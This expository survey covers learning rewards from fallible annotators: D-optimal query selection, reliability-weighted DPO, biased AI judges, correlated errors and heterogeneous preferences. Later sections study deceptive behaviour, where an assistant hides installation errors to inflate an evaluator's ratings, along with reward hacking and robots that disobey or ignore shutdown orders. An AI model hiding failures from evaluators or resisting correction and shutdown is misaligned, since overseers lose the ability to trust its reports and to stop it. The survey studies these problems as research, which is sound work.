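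The learner's remaining uncertainty about the weights is roughly an ellipsoid around its current estimate, with a volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$. A *D-optimal design* makes the determinant as large as possible and so makes this ellipsoid as small as possible. At each step, the algorithm asks the question, and picks the annotator, that would increase the determinant most. It then refits the weights and repeats the process. It doesn't have to calculate a new determinant for every candidate, because

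$$\det(H + c\,zz^\top) = \det H\,\big(1 + c\,z^\top H^{-1} z\big), \qquad c = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

It therefore only has to find the largest value of $c\,z^\top H^{-1}z$, where $c$ is again the Fisher information and $z^\top H^{-1}z$ is the variance of the learner's current estimate of the gap in value between the two replies.

Suppose, for example, that replies have only two features, correctness and brevity. The estimated weights are 1 and 2, and earlier answers have produced a diagonal information matrix with entries 4 and 1, so the learner is less certain about brevity. Annotator A has $\beta = 4$ and annotator B has $\beta = 1$ in every category.

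| Difference between first and second reply | $z$ | Estimated gap | Variance of the gap | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More correct | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| Briefer | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| More correct but less brief | (1, −1) | −1 | 1.25 | 0.353 | 0.246 |

For the last conversation, A would prefer the first reply with probability 0.018. The score is 16 × 0.018 × 0.982 × 1.25 = 0.353, the highest in the table, so the algorithm assigns this conversation to A. The determinant rises from 4 to 4 × 1.353 = 5.41, which shrinks the area of uncertainty by 14 percent.

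A would be a poor choice for the second conversation, where the answer is almost certain and B's score is about 20 times A's. The algorithm would also ask B about the last conversation if it were in a category where A had a $\beta$ of only 0.5, because A's score would fall to 0.073.

After A answers, the score for asking A the same question again is still 0.261, higher than any alternative. If the estimated weights stayed the same, the rule would ask A about this conversation fifteen times in a row before moving on. The published algorithm doesn't remove conversations after use, and it treats repeated answers as independent. A developer could easily add a removal step, but a large pool may also contain many similar conversations on which one person makes the same mistake.

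### What the guarantees and simulations establish

The algorithm is greedy, since it considers only the next answer. The researchers prove that, as the number of labels grows, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights still approaches the one with the smallest determinant that any design can achieve. Choosing only conversations or only annotators therefore cannot do better by this measure in the long run. The proof assumes that the learner knows every $\beta$ and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

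A second guarantee concerns the policy the learner chooses using its estimates. The learner calculates the lowest reward each policy could earn under any plausible set of weights, and picks the policy whose lowest reward is highest. It does this because always picking the reply with the highest estimated reward can fail if the data don't cover the best replies. The chosen policy's expected shortfall from the best policy decreases as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels.

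In the main simulation, the learner had to estimate five weights from 1,000 labels, choosing from 20 annotators and 10,000 conversations. The annotators' $\beta$ values were drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What the learner chose | Generalised variance (× 10⁻¹¹) | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 5.6 | 1.251 |
| Conversations only | 41.0 | 1.481 |
| Annotators only | 2,570.8 | 2.162 |
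| Neither (both random) | 190,034.9 | 3.296 |

Generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix. It combines the variances in all five directions, so it exaggerates the differences between methods. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 34,000, but the variance per direction differs by a factor of only about 8. Random selection would thus need roughly eight times as many labels to match the full method. Most of this gain comes from choosing conversations, and choosing annotators as well adds a factor of about 1.5.

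The error column is less encouraging. The researchers call it mean squared error but define it as the average distance from the true weights. Those weights are all 0.5 or −0.5, so estimating every weight as zero would give an error of 1.12, or 1.25 if squared. By either definition, this would be at least as good as the best method in the table. But the generalised variance suggests a typical error of only about 0.1 in each direction. Both columns could be right if the estimates varied little between runs but shared a large bias. Such estimates could still lead to good decisions if the weights were in the right proportions, because the best action in this simulation depends only on their ratios.

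The simulation also gives little evidence on whether to ask the less reliable annotators. The average gap in value between the two options is about 0.26, and at that gap the most informative $\beta$ would be about 9. Every annotator's $\beta$ was below 2, so for a typical conversation the most informative annotator was the most reliable one. The comparison did not include a learner that always asked the most reliable annotator. In another experiment, performance improved when the annotators' $\beta$ values covered a wider range, but widening the range from 0–1 to 0–3 also made the best annotators more reliable.

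### Tests on recorded preferences

In the experiments with language models, the researchers estimated the annotators' competence beforehand and then kept it fixed. They turned the PRISM data into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and fitted a $\beta$ for each group and topic together with the reward weights. Choosing an annotator therefore meant choosing a group. Because comparisons can't determine the overall scale of $\beta$, the researchers set $\beta$ to 1 for every group in the first topic. One such constraint would have fixed the scale, so the other 13 amount to assuming that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

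The algorithm then had a budget of 5,000 labels. It treated the estimates as exact, so it never asked a question to learn how competent an annotator was, as a POMDP with competence in its hidden state could. The researchers leave updating the estimates during querying to future work. In a simulation, they added random errors of up to 3 to the true $\beta$ values, and performance remained stable. However, all the errors were positive, and the researchers describe using them only to select queries, so the final fit may have used the correct values.

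The researchers tested the learned rewards by using them to pick one of the two to four recorded replies to each question, then looking up the score the human user had given that reply. They ran the algorithm with batches of 50 and 100 queries.

| What the learner chose | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
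| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Conversations only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (both random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

The full method did best with both batch sizes, and its lead was statistically significant, but it gained only 1.0 point over random selection with the smaller batches and 0.5 with the larger ones. Choosing only conversations did slightly worse than choosing at random, unlike in the simulation. The gains were larger on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two replies. With batches of 50, accuracy on the easy AlpacaEval questions rose from 79.0 percent under random selection to 90.6 percent. On programming tasks, the full method's accuracy was 56 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

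Methods for choosing annotators are hard to test on recorded data. Each PRISM comparison records only one user's judgement, so the dataset can't show how someone from another group would have answered. The researchers say the answers follow their model of the annotators, so they may have simulated some of the answers.

Two other datasets had no information about individual annotators, so the researchers used three language models as annotators instead. They estimated the models' $\beta$ values using a reward function fitted to the original data, which a developer starting from scratch would not have. They also required each model's values to add up to 10 across five categories, which made all three equally reliable on average.

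Choosing queries in batches of 50 instead of one at a time cut the computing time for one run of the simulation from 1,001 seconds to 28. But the algorithm fills each batch with the queries that score highest at that moment, even if they all provide the same information. In the simulation, the generalised variance rose from 5.6 to 7.6 with batches of 50 and to 9.4 with batches of 100. Even with batches of 50, the algorithm took about six hours on a single graphics processor for 5,000 labels on the language-model data.

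### Using reliability after the labels are in

Huang and colleagues select no queries at all, so their method is neither greedy nor forward-looking. Instead, they use their reliability estimates to change how a language model learns from labels that already exist. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Their method first uses the error tables to infer the most probable preference for each pair and discards probable ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight according to how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If $h$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, the weight is

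$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{1-h}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how steeply the weight rises with agreement. With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so the method reduces the influence of contested pairs without eliminating it.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MultiPref, and its replies were compared with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

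| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| Full method | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| Without reliability estimation | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Without agreement weights | 37.48% | 45.4% |

Estimating reliability produced most of the gain and also changed which pairs the model trained on. The share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties, and therefore discarded, rose from 12 percent under a plain vote to 29 percent with reliability estimates. Discarding the labels that annotators themselves were least confident in achieved about half of the improvement on Arena-Hard but much less on AlpacaEval.

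The results were less consistent elsewhere. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Arena-Hard win rate fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. The largest recovery was for another training method, SimPO, on HelpSteer2, where the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 6.1 to 26.1 percent, still below the 36.9 percent it scored before any of this training. Huang and colleagues also write that their reliability scores account for the difficulty of comparisons, but the error tables contain no term for it. An annotator given the hardest pairs could still look unreliable.

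### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

A developer can also have a language model judge some of the pairs. This costs little, but the model may consistently favour a particular style or whichever reply comes first. Checking it against human labels beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge that favours long replies may be right on average over random pairs yet mislead the learner on a selected set in which the longer reply is usually worse.

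Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore choose comparisons that help the learner separate the judge's bias from human preferences. They keep the usual formula for human choices and add a bias term for the judge:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot z + a\cdot w)}}$$

Here $w$ describes features of the pair that may sway the judge, such as a difference in length, and $a$ is the strength of each bias. The learner has to estimate both $\theta$ and $a$. If $A$ is the apparent information about the reward, $D$ is the information about the bias and $C$ measures the overlap between them, the information that remains about the reward is

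$$A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and the judge is biased only by length. The learner collects 100 judge labels on pairs where exactly one reply is correct, and each label contributes 0.2 units of apparent information.

| Length of the correct reply | Apparent information | Lost to the bias | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always longer | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Longer in half, equal in the rest | 20 | 10 | 10 |
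| Longer in half, shorter in the rest | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, the learner cannot tell whether the judge prefers correct replies or long ones. A design that ignored the bias would rate all three sets equally. Du and colleagues also give more weight to reward errors that would change the language model's behaviour. Their method chooses all the comparisons before any new labels arrive, so it optimises the batch as a whole but can't adapt to the answers. Labels from a separate human sample then help the learner distinguish the judge's bias from human preferences.

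They tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from different models, with 17 judges and 15 budget configurations. It reduced the average loss, measured by a proxy for how far the resulting policy fell short, by 29.1 percent compared with a similar design that ignored the overlap. They also prove that the method can do worse than that design if the learner has a poor description of the judge's biases.

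Du and colleagues choose which pairs to show the AI judge, whereas hybrid preference routing (HyPER), which Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2025, assigns each pair to either people or a model. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses these predictions to choose an allocation. It therefore compares whole allocations rather than choosing one query at a time. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several replies, but left open whether the gains carry over to training the language model itself.

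*Who Should We Listen to More?* applies a similar split to people with different preferences. The learner spends a limited budget on human judgments of selected comparisons, uses an AI's probabilities for the rest, and trains a language model on both. The evaluation measures how well the model serves different groups of users, since an allocation that is accurate on average may represent some of them poorly. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) address another version of the budget problem, in which a person can either supply the correct label or judge which of two AI outputs is better. Their method learns how to divide the budget between these tasks, and they prove that its estimates are as precise as possible when the sample is large.

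### Labour, prices and real answers

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models whose developers used fewer than 20 trained annotators. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the 5,000 labels in the PRISM experiment would cost between $500 and $3,500. These figures come from one developer, so they don't show how others screen their annotators or whether any deployed system plans its queries with a POMDP.

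The developers report that data quality mattered far more than quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial set brought almost no improvement, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the full collection, outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People labelled only a small part of the final data, but the developers attribute most of the gains to that part.

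Labelling times vary, but D-optimal selection counts every label as one unit of the budget. It tends to select pairs with competing advantages, such as a correct but long-winded reply and a brief but less accurate one, and these may also take people longest to judge. A developer who pays by the hour would need to divide each score by the expected cost of the label, which could change the ranking of both conversations and annotators.

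Active selection may also help less with real people than with simulated ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a faster way to track uncertainty in neural-network reward models and used it to greedily choose the comparison with the greatest expected information gain. In simulated control tasks, their method needed fewer labels than most competing methods, or about as many. But with labels from crowd workers, none of the active methods they tested did better than asking random questions. One possible reason is that their model assumes a single annotator with a fixed noise level, while the answers came from a crowd.

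## When teachers make the same mistakes

People who had the same training, read the same misleading web page or follow the same unclear instructions tend to make the same mistakes. Yet nearly every system described so far treats teachers' errors as independent once it has allowed for each teacher's competence and, in TurKontrol's case, the difficulty of the question. A model with a separate noise level for each member of a crowd would still make this strong assumption.

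Suppose five teachers answer questions that each have two equally likely answers, and each teacher is right 80 percent of the time. In the middle row of the table, all five give the same answer on a random fifth of the questions and answer the rest independently.

| How often the five share an answer | Majority is right | Majority is right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94.2% | 99.9% |
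| On one question in five | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

A learner that assumes independence will report 99.9 percent confidence in a unanimous answer in all three cases. Even occasional sharing makes that confidence far too high, because unanimous errors rise from one question in 3,125 to one in 25. Asking more teachers doesn't help much. In the middle case, a unanimous answer from ten teachers is right only 86 percent of the time, because ten teachers answering independently would rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests a common cause.

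The learner will also misjudge the teachers. Suppose that three of the five always give the same answer and the other two err independently, with all five still right 80 percent of the time. Given enough answers, Dawid and Skene's model fits best when it treats the three as perfect. Each of the other two agrees with them on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions, so the model rates those two at 68 percent. The learner then always follows the three and is right 80 percent of the time. If it had counted the three as one teacher and taken a majority vote with the other two, it would have been right 89.6 percent of the time. A planner that used these ratings would also keep sending its questions to the three.

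Gold questions can reveal the problem if all the teachers answer the same ones. Three independent teachers with 80 percent accuracy would all get the same question wrong one time in 125, while these three would do so one time in five. If each teacher got different gold questions, the learner would find out how accurate they are but not that their errors coincide.

### Questions outside everyone's expertise

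Teachers can also fail together because none of them knows the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let each teacher's rationality parameter depend on the question. A question compares two short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and teacher $j$ has

$$\beta_j(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \exp\!\left(-\lVert b\,([g(\sigma_1), g(\sigma_2)] - c_j)\rVert^2\right)$$

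Here $g$ summarises a clip, $c_j$ is the centre of the teacher's expertise and $b$ sets how quickly the expertise fades with distance. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, so expertise would increase with distance.) Some questions lie far from every centre, for instance when the two clips belong to different specialists' areas.

They tested this with four simulated teachers and PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains a robot from such comparisons. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with standard deviations.

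| Choice of teacher and question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, questions the reward models disagree about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher, same kind of question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher, pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert teacher clearly helped with walking. For balancing, the gain was only about 1.7 standard errors, so five runs are too few to confirm it. Pairs of similar clips are more likely to fall within one specialist's area, but they can be uninformative, which may be why they did worse on balancing.

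The learner received the true $\beta$ for every question, so these results show how much it helps to know teachers' expertise, but not whether a learner can work it out. Freedman and colleagues add that always choosing the highest $\beta$ ignores both the cost of an answer and how informative it will be. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) proposes dividing the problem into regions and learning a separate model of the experts in each one. That method learns from the results of its decisions, which a learner in a hidden utility bandit never sees.

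In this model, teachers guess when a question is outside their expertise, so their errors tend to cancel out, which would not happen if they all erred in the same direction.

### When the model of the teacher is wrong

People often misjudge the same thing in the same direction. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much such a bias can distort the inferred reward function if the learner's model of people leaves it out. The learner watches people perform a task instead of asking them for comparisons. The paper measures how far the model is from people's real behaviour using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

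In the worst case, no degree of accuracy in the model of the person is enough. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible value. In one example, the learner sees a single action, a number between 0 and 1. The constructed person is far more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around that number, but only if they hold one extreme set of preferences. Because the interval is so narrow, this barely changes their overall behaviour, but it makes the observed action strong evidence for those preferences.

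Real people are unlikely to be odd at exactly the points in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the value of chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If $\theta^*$ are the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average divergence between person and model})$$

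where $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the weights. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Collecting more data from people with the same bias doesn't lower it at all. The condition can also fail in ordinary cases, and the paper gives a simple navigation problem where it does.

They tested the relationship first on simulated people in mazes, who overrated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards, and then on real people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. A policy trained on their pooled play did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where the players were trying to land. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into its model of them.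 This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model of a bias is often good enough. But the researchers could describe the bias because they knew where the pad was, and a learner that doesn't know what people want lacks that kind of information.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A careful and unbiased evaluator will still be wrong if they can't see the important facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

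To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 12, a visible failure −10, a hidden failure −12 and skipping the job 0. The evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped job, and so values it at −6.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
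| Tries and shows any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0 | 3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −6 |

Training on this evaluator's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. The assistant would learn to show them only if the evaluator believed, with probability above 0.83, that an empty log meant a hidden failure. A higher $\beta$ would make this worse, because the evaluator would choose the wrong behaviour more consistently. Five evaluators who read the log the same way would agree, so a model that infers competence from agreement would give them excellent scores.

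Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, behaviour that looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. It might fill the log with unwanted detail to show that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if no behaviour both is best and looks best, the learned behaviour must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the evaluator sees.

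To address this, they model what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. The learner then applies the Boltzmann formula to the value the evaluator expects, rather than the true value, and infers the evaluator's preferences from their choices. Some preferences may still be impossible to infer. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the learner cannot tell from comparisons of logs how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

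The researchers tested four settings of two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. Standard training failed in all four, while training with the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. However, the method needs someone to specify the evaluator's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

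They also mention combining evaluations of partial records, which take fewer resources, with evaluations of full ones. The problem would again be choosing which teacher to ask, with the person who reads the full record as the expert. The planner would have to treat agreement among the evaluators of partial records as weak evidence about what they can't see.

### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets by cause. Annotators differed over how long a reply should be, how to format it, whether the model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. Many of these choices are matters of taste, but a competence score would treat one side as wrong.

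Suppose that eight of ten annotators prefer short replies and two prefer long ones. Half of the pairs differ only in length, and in the other half one reply contains a factual error. Everyone follows their own standard 90 percent of the time. The eight then agree with the consensus about 90 percent of the time. The two agree with it 90 percent of the time on facts but 10 percent on length, which averages to 50 percent, no better than chance. A learner that keeps one accuracy figure per person will ignore these two annotators, even on the facts they judge well, and a planner will stop asking them. Separate scores for each topic would let the learner use their answers about facts. But a learner that rates them at 10 percent on length would count each of their votes for a long reply as evidence for the short one.

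Repeating questions can help identify annotators who guess, because annotators with an unusual taste or a stable misunderstanding answer consistently. But it can't separate those last two groups, since an annotator who misread the instructions would be just as consistent as one with an unusual taste. To tell them apart, the learner needs outside information, such as the annotators' own reasons or gold questions limited to facts.

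Giving everyone equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Boltzmann model. For example, no single $\beta$ fits the opening section's pool of careful annotators and coin-flippers.

They also prove that anonymous answers are not enough to determine which option has the higher average value. Suppose that 60 percent of answers favour option X over option Y. This could happen if everyone prefers X by 0.41. It could also happen if two thirds of people prefer X by 2.18 and one third prefer Y by 6, in which case the average favours Y by 0.55.

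Standard training can then settle on something that few people much like. In one of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

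Medium has the lowest average, but the crowd chooses it over each alternative 50.3 percent of the time. With enough data, standard training therefore ranks it first.

The result also depends on which questions the learner asks, even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, raising the share of one minor option among the sampled replies from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. Using Pew Research Center opinion surveys, they estimated values for the answers to 1,519 questions. For 306 of them, some change in how alternatives are sampled would alter the ranking of the answers. A planner that selects its own queries can therefore change what the system learns, and not only how quickly it learns, unless all teachers share one utility function.

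Shirali and colleagues suggest recording which answers came from the same person. A person asked twice would choose X both times with probability 0.36 under the first explanation of the 60 percent figure, and 0.54 under the second. Both probabilities assume that a person's two answers are independent given their values. If people simply repeat themselves, as Rosenthal and colleagues say they do, the learner will mistake habit for strong preference.

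They also tested a method that uses labels from every group and trains only on pairs where all the groups agree. With three simulated groups who preferred different lengths, the share of test pairs on which a reward model agreed with the average preference rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. For direct preference optimisation, it rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The researchers redrew the groups' noisy answers until the groups agreed, so no pairs were discarded. With real annotators, the contested pairs would be lost, and they prove that with more than three groups, no training objective of this type can use those pairs and still guarantee the right answer. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each group and average them.

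Competence still matters when preferences are averaged, because a person who answers very consistently looks the same as one who cares a great deal. If the model gives everyone the same $\beta$, consistent people will have more influence on the average. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine preferences as a social and political question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

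A developer could instead use disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when simulated annotators disagree about it or the learner's own value estimates vary. The paper reports up to 93.6 percent fewer cases of a system exploiting a faulty reward. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high. That assumption would fail for the evaluators with the empty log, who would all approve of the hidden failure. The method would also discount rewards that people disagree about only because their tastes differ.

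### Obeying an overseer who can be wrong

A learner that models its teachers as fallible may also treat an order to stop as a possible mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's reward function and takes whatever action looks best.

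Their main argument is that if the robot's model is correct, its best policy can't do worse on average than blind obedience, because the robot can always choose to obey. They prove that the two policies do equally well only if the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

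The weight a system gives a correction therefore depends on its estimate of the overseer's competence. Suppose a system is 95 percent sure that its plan is good, and a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses. An overseer who is right 80 percent of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is bad rises only to 0.17, so the system continues. If five such overseers all tell it to stop and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 0.98 and it stops. But if the system has learned that the five always make the same mistakes, the probability is again only 0.17. A more accurate model of shared errors thus makes the system less likely to be misled when its overseers are all wrong, but also less responsive to correction.

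Milli and colleagues don't recommend acting on their result without safeguards, because the robot's model will be wrong in practice. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, orders that serve it will look like mistakes to the robot. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed blindly. When the models instead included irrelevant features, the robots obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

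How the robot infers the reward weights matters too. If it uses the weights that best fit the orders, with no prior, it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would justify it, provided the weights can be large enough. Misjudging the person's noise level doesn't change its actions, since the error only rescales the weights. The theoretically optimal robot may disobey such a first order, and misjudging the noise level can change its actions.

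The paper uses the first property as a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether weights fitted to each order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

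Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that such safeguards fail if the error is in the robot's own code. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a type of assistance game.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky action is worth 2 in one of two equally likely situations and −50 in the other. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot values the risky action at 54 in the dangerous situation. Evidence of danger makes a robot with this error favor the risky action more. The error and the dangerous situation coincide 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain otherwise.

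An instruction to shut down does not help, because the robot treats it as just more evidence. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the expected value rises to 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the states in which it can receive those instructions. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down with as much as it would have expected from carrying on, but this fails if the robot gains even a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown button.

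Milli and colleagues' test can fail in the same way. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will always ignore orders to shut down.

In later work, *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system that learns values will accept shutdown if four conditions hold. One is that the system knows everything the overseer observes. Another is that the overseer never requests an unnecessary shutdown, but a fallible overseer sometimes will. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also concludes that uncertainty about the reward is not a complete solution and suggests testing other mechanisms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward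 function can meet all five usual criteria for accepting correction across a class of POMDPs in which the agent can tamper with its own rewards.

Carey would put shutdown in a small, separate module that programmers can verify and that overrides everything else. An instruction to stop would then take effect whatever the system had concluded about the person who gave it. The rest of the system would still need to lack any incentive to disable the module, and he leaves open how to ensure that.

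## How hard the planning is and which shortcuts work

A learner that allows for unknown competence, uneven skills or shared mistakes has more to infer, and its planner has more possible futures to compare. The planners in the earlier sections reduced this work by simplifying the problem. For example, Dai and colleagues left individual workers out of the hidden state, and Freedman and colleagues gave their planner every teacher's $\beta$ in advance. Such simplifications are hard to avoid because exact planning is much harder when the planner can't observe the state.

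### What the general results prove

To compare planning problems, researchers ask of each one whether some policy's expected total reward reaches a given threshold. They then study how the time or memory needed to answer this yes-or-no question grows with the length of the problem's description. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

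| Planning problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The planner sees the state | P-complete |
| The planner never observes anything, finite horizon | NP-complete |
| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations, finite horizon | NEXP-complete |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | Undecidable |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the first three results in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The paper also shows that, even after unlimited computing in advance, a system most likely could not carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step.

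Even a nearly optimal policy can be hard to find. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several types of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best unless some widely held beliefs about computational complexity are false.

A planner can also consider only policies short enough to write down, such as "ask until one answer leads by two votes". *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding the best such policy in the class NP$^{\text{PP}}$, which lies within PSPACE. Even the exact expected reward of one small policy is hard to calculate. A developer can still estimate it by simulating the policy many times, which is how most of the systems in the earlier sections were compared.

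These results measure time relative to the size of the full problem description, which includes a list of every state. That list can be very long even when the problem can be described briefly. For example, ten teachers, each with two possible levels of competence, give 2,048 states for a single image. For some very compact problem descriptions, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports the stronger result that no algorithm can find the optimal policy in polynomial time.

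With an infinite horizon, the yes-or-no question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this for POMDPs with and without discounting in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, and extended their results to the corresponding approximation problems. With discounting, however, a planner can ignore the distant future and lose little. In the conference example, no day is worth more than 8 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a planner that ignores everything after day 666 loses less than 1 point in total. Planning 666 days ahead is still far beyond any exact method.

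Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents who share a goal but each see different things. They proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents, if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents each learn the position of one square on a board and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other received. The agents can be sure that their tiles fit the rules only if they agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole board. A binary number of about 20 digits can specify a board with a million squares on each side, so a short problem description can require a plan with a trillion entries.

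General assistance games also fall into this harder class, but a hidden utility bandit does not, because its teachers answer by a fixed rule and only the learner makes decisions.

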